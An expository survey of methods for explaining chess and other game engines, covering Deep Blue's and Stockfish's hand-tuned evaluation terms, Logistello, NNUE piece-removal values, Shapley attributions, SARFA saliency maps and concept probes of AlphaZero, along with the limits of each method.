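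In chess, a useful formula would have to treat White's choices differently from Black's, because "On every branch, White keeps the queen" is false if White blunders the queen on even one branch. "Every branch" also covers only the branches the search sampled.

This is the only one of these projects that tested its explanations on people. In a survey, 82 participants rated the written answers as easier to understand, more satisfying, more complete and more helpful for judging reliability than a map or a display of the search tree. The advantage was larger among the roughly 40 percent who knew nothing about Monte Carlo tree search. But An and colleagues only asked participants whether they understood, and did not test whether they could predict the program's next decision or spot a bad one. Ratings can be a poor guide to whether an explanation helps. The survey also compared prose written to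 answer a specific question with general-purpose displays.

Two later systems use language models so that people can ask questions in their own words. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that keeps the logic and uses the model to translate each question into it. On 620 questions, a GPT model scored 42 percent on an automatic measure of factual consistency when it answered directly and 72 percent with the logic.

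In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) drop the logic and give the model the statistics directly. They tried 21 questions about a small game in which a player crosses slippery ice, and 15 of the answers mentioned all the evidence they were checking for. Mentioning the evidence doesn't make an answer reliable, however. Their sample answer puts the risk of moving down at 34.1 percent in one sentence and at 78.4 percent a few lines later.

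All these systems take the values in the tree as given. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) tried to connect the tree to the network by comparing Leela's internal activity on positions from the best line with its activity on positions from weaker lines. The method picked out features that seemed to correspond to ideas such as a threat by a rook, though Poupart chose the examples by hand. A simple classifier then used the features to predict whether a position came from the best line or a weaker one. Its predictions of the best line were right 58 percent of the time, not much better than guessing.

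## Explaining a hand-tuned evaluation function

A log of either kind of search shows which positions decided a move, but not why those positions got their scores. If the evaluation function is hand-tuned, a reader can see why by splitting each score into its named terms.

### Splitting a score into terms

Most hand-tuned evaluation functions are weighted sums:

f(P) = w₁c₁(P) + w₂c₂(P) + … + wₙcₙ(P)

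Each c measures one feature of the position P, such as how many more squares White's pieces can safely reach than Black's. The weight w is the value of one unit of that feature. The score is the sum of the products w × c, so each product is exactly what its feature contributed to the score.

To explain why an engine preferred move A to move B, a reader can go to the end of each move's best line and compare the two positions term by term. Here is an invented example, in centipawns from White's point of view:

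| Term | After A | After B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0 | +100 | −100 |
| Mobility | +35 | −10 | +45 |
| King safety | +60 | −40 | +100 |
| Pawn structure | −15 | +5 | −20 |
| Total | +80 | +55 | +25 |

A leaves White a pawn worse off than B, but with a safer king and more active pieces. If the programmer cut the weight of king safety by more than a quarter, B would score higher than A, provided the search still reached the same two positions.

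This explanation is faithful because it consists of the numbers the engine added up, and a player can learn from it. Real evaluation functions have many more terms, and these are not always simply added together.

### Deep Blue's 8,000 patterns

The chips in Deep Blue recognized about 8,000 patterns, some as simple as a certain piece on a certain square, and added up their values. Campbell and colleagues count 8,150 numbers that the team could set, 54 in separate registers and 8,096 in tables. Some of these apply only to impossible positions, such as pawns on the first rank. After Deep Blue lost its first match to Kasparov in 1996, the team redesigned the evaluation function, increasing the number of features from around 6,400 to over 8,000. They added some of the new ones to address specific problems in those games and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

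There were too many values to set one at a time, so a program called the evaluation function generator set related values together, based on the position at the start of the search. Static values stayed the same throughout the search. Dynamic values, such as those for king safety and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), also varied with the pieces left in the position under evaluation.

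If the search followed a line in which the players traded queens, the dynamic values adjusted, but the static ones still suited a position with queens. Campbell and colleagues thought that rerunning the generator after such a change would help a great deal, but it took too long. Deep Blue could therefore score the same position differently in two searches that started from different positions, so a full explanation of a score has to include the position the search started from.

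The chips first calculated a fast evaluation from the pieces, their squares and a few other quick terms. If that was good enough, they skipped the slow evaluation, which covered king safety and pawn structure. A complete list of terms for a position where they skipped it would include some that the machine never calculated.

### Rooks on files

Campbell and colleagues explain one table in full, the one for rooks on files (the columns of the board). For each file and each side, the chip checked five things:

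| Check | Possible results |
|---|---|
| Whether there is an enemy pawn on the file | 2 |
| How well the enemy blocks the file or protects that pawn | 4 |
| Whether the side has a pawn of its own on the file | 2 |
| How many of its rooks on the file are not behind its own pawns | 3 |
| How close the file is to the centre | 4 |

That makes 192 combinations, and each side had a table with one entry per combination. On a file with no enemy pawn, for example, the second check distinguishes a rook that can safely reach the last two ranks from one that faces a knight or bishop protected by a pawn. An enemy pawn protected by another pawn has its own category, "granite".

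Each entry contained a base value, which went straight into the score, and two multipliers for king safety, one for kings castled on the same side and one for kings castled on opposite sides. If the file was next to the enemy king, the chip multiplied the base value by 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 and included the result in its king-safety calculation. It then scaled king safety by the material on the board, reducing it almost to zero in an endgame.

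Suppose a rook on an open file has a base value of 20 and a multiplier of 1.5. When the rook is next to the enemy king and most of the pieces are still on the board, it adds 20 directly and another 30 through king safety. In an endgame, it adds little more than 20. Chess players would recognize the idea that an open file is worth more when it leads toward a king that other pieces can attack.

The scaling also encouraged Deep Blue to trade pieces whenever its own king was less safe than its opponent's. King safety could therefore be the reason for a trade on the far side of the board that changed nothing around the king.

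As an exception, a rook got about half the value of an open file if it stood behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn and so might soon leave the file. Campbell and colleagues describe this feature as critically important in game 2 of the 1997 match.

### Logistello's fitted weights

In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any enemy discs they trap in a line. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. In August 1997, the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. In *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, Buro (2000) describes how he built Logistello's evaluation function. Early versions had a handful of features whose weights he set by hand. In the final version, he still chose which groups of squares the program looked at, but fitted the weights to data.

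Each feature is a complete arrangement of one group of squares. The eight squares along an edge can each be white, black or empty, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 arrangements. The nine squares in a corner block give 3⁹ = 19,683. Every arrangement that occurs often enough in the data has its own weight. To score a position, the program looks up the weights for 46 such groups and adds them to a term for whether the number of empty squares is odd or even. It has separate weights for each of 13 stages of the game.

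Buro generated several million positions from games the program played against itself and labelled each with its minimax value r, or an approximation. He then chose the weights that minimize the total squared error

Σ (r − f(P))²

over all the positions. This gave him about 1.2 million weights. The gain in strength over his previous fitting method was equal to searching two plies deeper.

The function is still a sum, and anyone can read off what each lookup contributed. But Othello players think about stable discs (which the opponent can never turn over), mobility and who will move last. Logistello has no term for mobility, whose effect is spread over the lookups for rows, columns and diagonals. A disc in the corner affects six lookups. Buro counts this as an advantage, because the programmer only has to guess the building blocks of a feature and can leave its exact form to the fitting. It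 is a drawback for someone who wants an explanation, because the terms of the sum no longer match concepts that players know.

### Stockfish's printout

Stockfish kept those words. Until its developers removed the hand-tuned evaluation, a user could type "eval" and get the score of a position term by term. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, gives a sample printout for a position in which Black is a pawn ahead and has the move. The table shows its six main terms, in pawns from White's point of view:

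| Term | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Space | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| Seven other terms together | +0.01 | −0.21 |
| Total (rounded) | −1.03 | −2.14 |

The table has two columns because the engine calculates every term twice and blends the results according to how much material is left. Here both sides still have a queen, two rooks and three minor pieces, so the middlegame column gets most of the weight. A player can see from the table that Black has an extra pawn and a dangerous passed pawn, and that White's more active pieces only partly make up for them. No blend of −1.03 and −2.14 gives the final score of −1.00, so the engine must have made a further adjustment that the table does not list.

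Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, measured how much each of this evaluation's 13 terms contributed to its variation across 100,000 positions. Material accounted for 57 percent. A term called "winnable", which reduces the score in endings that are hard to win, accounted for 15 percent, king safety for 9 and mobility for only 3.5. But these averages are a poor guide to particular moves. Two reasonable moves often lead to equal material, so the difference between their scores comes from the smaller terms. In Sobczyk's position, mobility is the largest middlegame term.

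### From terms to commentary

*Automated Chess Tutor* (Sadikov, Možina and colleagues, 2007) describes a program that turns a breakdown of this kind into sentences, to tell a player what a score like −0.39 means. The program uses Crafty, a free engine, to find the principal variation after a move, then subtracts the terms of the starting position from those of the position at the end of the line. If a term has changed in the player's favour, the program writes that the move "aims to" achieve the change. Otherwise, it writes that the move "allows" the change.

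The raw output is clumsy, so chess experts wrote about 25 rules to tidy it up. Some delete pairs of comments that cancel out. Others combine small terms into a familiar idea. For example, the program writes "Black has an active bishop pair" if several terms for Black's two bishops add up to at least 65 points in Black's favour. One rule handles a term that improves when a bad bishop either gets more room or is traded, because the raw comment makes no sense after a trade.

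In a 1994 game between Kasparov and Alexei Shirov, Crafty rated a rook move for Black above the move Shirov played. After applying the rules, the program generated a comment that Black had improved the pawn structure and the activity of the pieces, and that White no longer had a strong knight. The comment also listed two drawbacks for Black, the loss of the bishop pair advantage and the improvement of White's bishop.

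This commentary is sensible but omits the largest change. King tropism, which measures how close pieces are to the enemy king, had moved 51 points in Black's favour, compared with 27 for pawn structure. The program did not mention it because the rule about attacks on the king requires more than 60 points. The polished comments were easier to read than the raw ones but further from what Crafty had calculated. Sadikov and colleagues support their method with worked examples like this one, but they did not test whether players learned from the comments.

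Later programs work similarly. ChessBase's *Position tutor* describes a commercial program that comments "Black castles and slightly improves King safety". The program does not explain "slightly", but the article's writer suggests it is because Black has already moved one of the pawns in front of the king. Chesslablab's *Chess Tutor*, an open-source program, writes a sentence for each feature it finds and ends by counting the features on each side. Such a count gives a small advantage in the centre as much weight as a decisive advantage in material.

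### Where the terms stop explaining

This kind of commentary relies on each term having a meaning of its own, and some terms do not. The Chessprogramming wiki's *King Safety* page gives a common formula in which the engine adds up the values of all attacks near the enemy king and multiplies the sum by a percentage that depends on the number of attacking pieces: 0% for one piece, 50% for two and 75% for three. Suppose a queen's attacks are worth 80 and a knight's 20. Either piece alone scores nothing, but together they score 50. Removing either one loses all 50 points, so the knight's contribution has no single correct value.

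Stockfish's evaluation had similar complications. A University of Vermont course page reproduces code for the middlegame part, in which the "winnable" term takes the running total of all the other terms as an input. A change in pawn structure could therefore also change "winnable".

The weights can also be hard to explain. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* (2020), the project tested and tuned the terms on Fishtest, its system for playing large numbers of test games, so a weight could stay in the program simply because it won more games. For example, in the Stockfish 12 source code, which Debian keeps in its software archive, a knight on an outpost (an advanced square that enemy pawns cannot attack) gets 56 points in the middlegame and 34 in the endgame. A knight on a "bad outpost", at the side of the board with few targets, loses 7 points in the middlegame but gains 36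 in the endgame, two more than on a good one. A comment in the code calls this a "reduced bonus" but gives no chess reason for the number.

Even a term with a clear meaning describes the position at the end of the principal variation, which may be many plies after the move. Sadikov and colleagues found this especially awkward when explaining bad moves. Suppose a careless pawn move by White gives Black's knight a strong outpost, and later in the line Black trades the knight for a bishop and damages White's pawns. The program will comment that the move loses the bishop pair and weakens the pawns. It won't mention the outpost, as a teacher would, because the knight is no longer on the board at the end of the line.

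Finally, a clear reason can still misjudge the position. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where Stockfish's hand-tuned evaluation and its neural network disagreed about who was clearly better. They found that the hand-tuned evaluation often overestimated the danger from a rook or queen that could immediately attack the king. The two also disagree about Sobczyk's position, where the hand-tuned terms add up to an advantage of about a pawn for Black, while the network gave White an advantage of 1.54.

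### Changing one term

The best defence of hand-tuned evaluation is that when it goes wrong, a person can find the term responsible and change it. In *Dev Builds » 20170518-0119*, the Stockfish developer snicolet (2017) describes a fault in the king-danger term, which counted only toward the middlegame score. If Stockfish was attacking the king on one side of the board, an equal trade on the other side shifted the blend of middlegame and endgame scores toward the endgame. This reduced the value of the attack, although the attack had not changed. The fix was to count a fraction of king danger in the endgame score too. The fault came from a bad interaction between two parts of the evaluation, but the developer could describe it in chess terms and fix it in one place.

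Deep Blue's team had tools for finding such faults. One repeatedly adjusted the weights of selected features and flagged any weight that never settled, which suggested that its feature needed more context. As a result, the team reworked the features for mobility, king safety and rooks on files for the 1997 chips. Another compared the program's preferences with those of experts and showed that the weights for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low. The team raised them before the match, and Campbell and colleagues report some evidence that this improved the program's play.

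A user can also switch a term off and see whether the engine still chooses the same move. If the move changes, it depended on that term, given all the others. This does not show that the term is right, and the other weights may need retuning after a permanent change. The Chessprogramming wiki warns that hidden dependencies between features can make an evaluation function hard to maintain.

### Why Stockfish removed its terms

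From version 12 in 2020, Stockfish contained both a neural network and the hand-tuned evaluation, which the developers no longer improved. They deleted the old code in the summer of 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the developers' reasons for the removal. They considered the old evaluation "probably the best of its class", but it made up roughly a quarter of the program's code and hardly affected its strength. They had kept it partly because they hoped to find in it new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but after five releases they had found neither. By then the engine used it only in positions nearly decided by a large difference in material, where speed mattered more than accuracy. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the program's rating by about 2 Elo. The developers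 hoped that a faster, less accurate network could replace it in these positions, and version 16.1 added a second, smaller network for positions that are easily decided.

The developers did not discuss explanation, but some users did. One participant in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023) complained that the developers did not care about giving players a tool to improve with, and argued that they could have kept the old evaluation as an option with almost no loss of strength. Another contributor had wanted to switch positional terms on or off to suit a player's level. The case for removal was strong if only playing strength mattered, because the hand-tuned evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to the *Syzygy tablebases* page of Stockfish's documentation. Anyone who wants the old term-by-term printout now has to run an earlier version.

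## Explaining a neural network's evaluation piece by piece

Stockfish no longer has hand-tuned terms, so a player cannot get a list of reasons from the engine for why a position scores +1.54. But a program can estimate what each piece contributes by taking it off the board and scoring the position again. How well this works depends partly on how the network turns a board into a number.

### From the board to a score

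According to the wiki page *Stockfish NNUE*, Yu Nasu introduced NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") for shogi in 2018, and Hisayori Noda built it into Stockfish a year later. The network has to be small because an alpha-beta search scores so many positions. Sandmann and colleagues point out that NNUE runs on an ordinary processor, whereas Leela's much larger network runs on a graphics processor and scores far fewer positions.

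The basic inputs are yes-or-no facts that combine the square of one side's king with the type, colour and square of one piece, such as "White's king is on g1 and there is a black knight on e5". Stockfish 14 has 11 × 64 × 64 = 45,056 of these inputs for each side, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. At most 32 are on at once for each side, one per piece. A later change mirrors the board so that the king is always on the right-hand half, which halves the size of the first layer (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005*, 2021).

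The first layer stores a column of weights for every input and adds up the columns of the inputs that are on. When a knight moves from f3 to e5, the program subtracts the column for f3 and adds the one for e5. If the knight captures something, the program also subtracts the captured piece's column. The rest of the sum stays the same, so updating the network takes little computation. A king move takes more because it changes all the inputs for that side.

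The later layers are much smaller than the first. In Stockfish source code from before the threat inputs described below, the first layer produces 3,072 numbers for each side, the next two produce 15 and 32, and the last step produces a single score. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) describes eight versions of the small layers, of which the network uses one depending on the number of pieces on the board. It also describes a shortcut that gives each input its own value and adds it directly to the output.

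The shortcut is a plain sum, so a program could itemize it like a hand-tuned evaluation, but it may explain little of the score. Sobczyk's 2021 printout, whose hand-tuned terms favoured Black, also splits up the network's score. From Black's point of view, the shortcut contributed +0.57 and the small layers −2.12, for a total of −1.54 after rounding, so the shortcut favoured Black even though the total favoured White.

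The small layers are harder to break down by piece because they replace any number below zero with zero. Suppose one of these numbers starts at −0.8, a white queen near the black king adds 0.6, and a white knight adds 0.5. Either piece alone has no effect because the number stays below zero, but together they raise it to 0.3. In the king-safety formula of hand-tuned engines, one piece's effect also depended on the others, but a programmer had chosen and named that rule.

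### Inputs with names

Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added "threat inputs". Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) explains that each one represents a piece attacking the square another piece occupies. For example, an input might mean "a white knight on f3 attacks a black pawn on e5". Stockfish kept the older inputs for kings and pieces.

The developers have changed the list several times since. In February they dropped the inputs for attacks on a king, which saved 13 megabytes and did not measurably weaken the engine (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) gives the test results). In April they added inputs for pawns that push against other pawns, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026). The current version, Stockfish 19, removes more threat inputs as redundant and adds inputs for pairs of pawns.

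These inputs do little to make the score easier to explain, even though a chess player understands their names. In the hand-tuned evaluation, the "threats" term had a value in pawns that a user could read off. A threat input instead adds a column of numbers to the first layer, and their effect on the score depends on everything else on the board. The list of inputs also does not show what the network has learned to take into account. Attacks on the king are no longer on the list, but the network can still compute them from the positions of the pieces.

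Another change in Stockfish 19 does help. In May 2026, the developers retired the smaller network from version 16.1, which had scored positions with a large difference in material. Removing a queen could switch the engine from one network to the other, and part of the change in the score then came from the difference between the networks. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) mentions a game in which Stockfish seemed to misjudge a fortress, a position that the stronger side cannot break into, because the small network was scoring it.

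### Removing one piece at a time

The simplest way to value a piece x in a position P is to subtract the score without it from the score with it:

value of x = E(P) − E(P without x)

Stockfish's "eval" command printed these values from 2021 until April 2026, when the developers removed them (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510* (2026)). Players can still get similar values from a browser extension, which its developer describes in *The REAL value of chess pieces*.

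In Sobczyk's position, White's queen is worth 12.4 pawns and Black's only 5.04. This is useful because a fixed table of piece values would give both queens the same value. But the piece values do not add up to the network's score. White's pieces total about 42.4 and Black's about 26.2, a difference of about 16 pawns, while the network's score is only 1.54 in White's favor. This happens because many pieces depend on one another, and removing any one of them also removes their joint effect.

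In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) used Stockfish 17 at depth 20 to calculate about 12 million values like these from one set of grandmaster games and nearly as many from Magnus Carlsen's games. They trained networks to predict the values without running the engine. A network given only a piece's type, colour and square was off by an average of 0.78 pawns on the first set, and one also given the rest of the board was off by 0.65.

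The better network can distinguish good pieces from bad ones. It valued a black bishop on g7 at 4.53 pawns in a position where White's pawns blocked its diagonal, and at 9.50 in another where the bishop helped attack a white pawn. The simpler networks valued both bishops at 5.39. But an average error of 0.65 pawns is large compared with the differences that often decide between two good moves. The networks' values are also predictions of the removal value, so they have the same problems.

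### Sharing the score

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a total among the members of a team. Suppose an evaluation gives White 500 centipawns for a rook alone, 100 for a pawn alone and 700 for both together, perhaps because the rook supports the pawn's advance. Removing the rook from the pair lowers the evaluation by 600, and removing the pawn lowers it by 200. These drops total 800, because valuing each piece by simply removing it counts the extra 100 they are worth together twice.

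The Shapley method puts the pieces on the board in every possible order and averages what each one adds:

| Order | Rook adds | Pawn adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rook first | 500 | 200 |
| Pawn first | 600 | 100 |
| Average | 550 | 150 |

The averages add up to exactly 700, with the extra 100 split equally. For n pieces, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

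where S runs over every set of the other pieces, |S| is the number of pieces in the set, and f is the evaluation. The factor in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before piece i.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) applies SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, to Stockfish 17.1. Forced mates have no sensible score in centipawns, so Spinnato converted each centipawn score s to a winning chance for White, 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368s)). He left both kings on the board, so the starting point is two bare kings, with a chance of 50 percent.

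His first example has two white rooks on e3 and e4 against a black queen. There are only eight boards to evaluate:

| Pieces besides the kings | White's winning chance |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rook on e3 | 98% |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Rook on e3 and queen | 28.3% |
| Rook on e4 and queen | 27.7% |
| Both rooks and queen | 50% |

Averaging over the six orders gives each rook +28 percentage points and the queen −56, which cancel out and leave 50 percent.

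Spinnato's other examples show what a player might learn from such numbers. In one, a white pawn lowers White's chances because it stands between White's rook and the black king. In another, a trapped black rook contributes 32 points to Black's side, while White's active rook contributes 56 points to White's side. He also compared engines on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish valued a white rook well above the black queen, while Leela valued them about equally.

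The number of boards doubles with each added piece. Fourteen pieces besides the kings give 16,384 boards, and a full set of 30 gives over a billion. Spinnato evaluated at most 10,000 boards per position and considers about 14 pieces the practical limit. The position in his comparison of engines has 16, so those values are estimates from a sample, and small differences between the engines may be due to chance.

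Pálsson and Björnsson had earlier used Shapley values to divide Stockfish's hand-tuned score among its named terms rather than among the pieces. Because that evaluation is close to a plain sum, nearly all of each term's share comes from the term itself. A neural network has no such terms to switch off, but a researcher can train a simple model to reproduce the network's scores from named features and explain that model instead. Pálsson notes that the simpler the model is, the less closely it tends to match the network.

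### Boards that no game could reach

Removing a piece can produce an illegal position. In Sobczyk's printout, Black's pawn on h4 has a value of +1.17 for White, as though Black would be better off without it. But without the pawn, Black's rook on h5 attacks the white king on h1, and it is Black's turn, so Black could capture the king. The network scored this position even though it is illegal.

Removing the bishop on e8 causes a related problem, because White's queen then gives check and Stockfish does not use the network's score when a king is in check. This may be why the bishop is worth only 1.62 pawns, about half as much as Black's other bishop. Each removal also switched the network to a different version of its small layers, because the position has 25 pieces, the fewest that its original version handles. The two versions' scores differ by only 0.06 pawns before any removal, but the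 version for boards with the most pieces would have put Black ahead by 1.37.

Tang and colleagues left out the values they could not compute, about 1 percent of the total. Some were missing because Stockfish behaved unpredictably when running on several threads, and others because removing the piece made the position illegal. In their example of the second case, the piece shields its king from an attack. So the method can fail to value an obviously important piece.

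Spinnato tried to repair illegal boards by giving the move to the other side. If the board was still illegal, he counted it as a draw, however many pieces either side had. This keeps the calculation going, but both fixes can give a board the wrong value, because one move can decide a chess game and a side with an extra queen is usually winning.

Legal boards can also be unlike anything in the actual game. The Shapley formula averages over boards with different numbers of the other pieces, giving each number, from none to all, equal weight. With 14 pieces, half the weight in each piece's value therefore falls on boards with six or fewer of the other 13. On boards this sparse, an extra rook often wins outright, whatever its role in the original position.

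### What an additive split hides

The rook and pawn would also get credits of 550 and 150 if they were worth those amounts independently. Losing the rook would then leave White with 150, whereas it would actually leave 100. The credits include the effect of the pieces' cooperation but don't show that they cooperate.

The same is true of the two rooks and the queen. The queen on c6 pins the rook on e4 to White's king, yet both rooks get a value of +28. White would lose about 22 points if either rook were removed from the real board. Spinnato warns that the values do not predict the effect of removing a piece and are not instructions to move or trade it. He suggests they could help students, but he did not test this.

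An attribution shows which pieces matter to a score, but not why a move is good. In one of Spinnato's examples, from a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, White's best move was a quiet king move to g1. The calculation never removes the kings from the board, so it gives no value to the piece that should move.

### From a score to a move

Saliency maps colour the squares or pieces that matter most to a program's output. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA, a saliency method for individual moves. Its first example is a position in which Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. The bishop is safe there because a knight on a4 protects it. White's queen on d1 has no part in the trap, but older maps also highlight it because removing a queen changes the score of every move.

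SARFA therefore looks at how the chosen move compares with the others. It converts the engine's scores for all legal moves into shares that add up to 1, then removes a piece and measures two things. Δp is how much the chosen move's share falls. D measures how much the other moves change relative to one another, and the method turns it into K = 1 / (1 + D), which is close to 1 when they hardly change. The importance of the piece is

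2KΔp / (K + Δp)

which is high only if both numbers are high. Here are some invented figures for the bishop move:

| Piece removed | Δp | K | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight that protects the bishop | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Queen that affects all moves equally | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Pawn whose removal makes another move attractive | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 players rated 1600 to 2000. Each player received 15 puzzles, with either no map or one of three kinds:

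| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues (2018) | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues (2018) | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players did better with SARFA than without a map, but much worse with either of the older maps, so a poor explanation can evidently be worse than none. Puri and colleagues write that the maps by Iyer and colleagues were marginally better than no map, but their own figures show the opposite.

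The good result for SARFA is harder to interpret. In a puzzle, the engine's move is the solution, so a map that highlights the pieces involved in that move works as a hint. The experiment did not test whether seeing the maps made players better at solving later puzzles without them, so it does not show that they learned anything. The maps also do not show what the highlighted pieces do. Because the method works by removing pieces, it cannot mark an empty square, though Pálsson points out that an open file may matter because it is empty.

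### Testing the maps

Pálsson tested seven ways of ranking pieces on a network for Breakthrough, using a board of 5 by 6 squares. He removed the piece that each method ranked as most important, let the program play the game out against itself, and compared the results with those after removing the lowest-ranked piece. In positions that the network rated as even, the player to move won 51 percent of games with nothing removed. Four of the methods gave these results:

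| Method | Wins after removing the top-ranked piece | Wins after removing the bottom-ranked piece |
|---|---|---|
| Simple removal | 31% | 46% |
| Shapley values, from a sample | 38% | 58% |
| LIME, a simple model fitted to similar boards | 34% | 55% |
| Gradient, the effect of a tiny change in each input | 49% | 52% |

The gradient map failed in these positions. The piece it ranked highest hardly mattered more than the one it ranked lowest. The other three methods found pieces that mattered, though removing the lowest-ranked piece should ideally have changed little.

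A test that removes pieces may favour methods that also remove pieces, so Pálsson added one that leaves the board unchanged. In positions four plies before a win, he measured how much importance each method gave to the piece that went on to win. LIME and Shapley values did best, and simple removal did worst, although it had done well at finding the top-ranked piece. Success on one test therefore does not guarantee success on another. Breakthrough is also much simpler than chess, with only one kind of piece and a tiny board.

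He also trained a model to predict the maps from simple facts about each piece. The most important fact was how far the piece had advanced. This makes sense because the game is a race to the far side of the board, but it suggests that much of a detailed-looking map may reflect only that one fact.

People are not good at spotting unreliable saliency maps. Pálsson cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people used these maps to judge which concept mattered to an image classifier. They were right 52 percent of the time but felt very confident. Maps from networks with random weights can also look much like maps from trained ones, so highlighting sensible pieces is not evidence that a map reflects what the network has learned.

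In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) applied Grad-CAM, a popular gradient method, to Leela networks. It highlighted important pieces, but they thought it safe to assume that the network also used pieces outside the highlighted areas. They therefore built a filter that hides parts of the board before the network receives it, and trained the filter together with a new network. The new network learned to reproduce the original's move probabilities while the filter hid as much as possible.

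The new network cannot read pieces that the filter has hidden, a guarantee that ordinary saliency maps don't offer. This guarantee doesn't extend to the original Leela network, which may use the hidden pieces. Hiding more pieces also tends to make the new network less accurate. And because the filter takes the whole board as input, its choice of which pieces to hide can pass information about them to the new network.

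## Testing whether a network represents human concepts

Saliency maps and Shapley values attribute a network's output to pieces or squares. Chess players also explain positions with concepts that belong to no single piece, such as mobility or king safety. A neural network computes thousands of numbers, called activations, between the board and its output, but none of them is labeled with a concept. To test whether a concept can be read from the activations, researchers train a simple model, called a probe, to predict the concept from them.

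### How to train a probe

The researcher first chooses a concept that a program can compute for any position, either a yes-or-no fact, such as whether White has both bishops, or a number, such as Stockfish's mobility term. The program labels a large set of positions. The researcher then runs the network on the same positions and records the activations at one layer.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* applied this method to a network with 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 activations. For a concept with value c, the probe's prediction is a weighted sum of the activations z plus a constant, w · z + b. Training chooses the weights that minimize

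(1/N) Σ (w · z + b − c)² + λ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

The first part is the average squared error over N labelled positions. The second part is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the sum into a probability.

The researcher then scores the probe on positions that it did not train on:

r² = 1 − Σ (c − prediction)² / Σ (c − average c)²

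A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The AlphaZero team trained most of its probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on another 30,000.

Two controls help interpret the score. The first is a probe trained on the network's input, the raw board. If a probe on layer 10 does much better than this one, the network's computation has made the concept easier to read. The second is a probe trained to predict random numbers, which shows whether a probe with 16,384 inputs could fit any target. The researcher repeats the procedure for every layer and for copies of the network saved during training.

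### What a high score shows

The board already contains all the information about a position, so a network can only rearrange it. An encrypted photograph contains the same information as the original, but nobody can recognize the subject. A high score shows that a layer has put the concept into a form that a weighted sum can detect.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful enough one could work out king safety from the bare board, and its success would not be evidence about the network. But a simple probe may miss a concept that the network stores in a more complicated way. Pálsson notes that researchers still disagree about which kind to use, and that probes often do remarkably well even on untrained networks.

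A high score also does not show that the network uses the concept. The probe may have found something that tends to occur with the concept. Even if the network does represent the concept itself, the later layers may not use it.

### AlphaZero, 2021

The AlphaZero team took concepts from the hand-tuned evaluation of Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. AlphaZero had learned only from its own games, so it could not have copied these concepts from people, but probes could still predict many of them from the network's activations. From 64,000 training steps onward, a probe on the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75.

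Different concepts became readable at different layers. The score for "the opponent threatens checkmate" rose throughout the network, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible moves. (Later researchers probed for specific future moves.) The scores for threats and material imbalance peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The team suggested that the network either uses this information and discards it or converts it into a form that a linear probe cannot read. Several concepts involving pawns were hardly readable at any layer, possibly because the penalty on weights makes it hard to track so many pieces.

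In the 12 extreme cases where the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such captures because the quiescence search handles them. AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate a position in the middle of an exchange, so it makes sense that its activations reflect the capture.

The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from a few concepts and followed their weights through a million steps of training. The results line up with changes in its opening play:

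| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | Material becomes a strong predictor of the value output |
| 25,000–60,000 | The policy output adopts standard openings |
| From about 32,000 | Many concepts become readable, and king safety, threats and mobility help predict the value output |
| By about 128,000 | The weights for the pieces approach their textbook values |

For example, the total probability that the policy output gave to the four most common replies to 1. e4 rose from 20 to 80 percent during the second of these periods. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages without seeing the other results. He thought the copy from 16,000 steps misjudged material, and that later copies differed mainly in how well they assessed attacks on the king.

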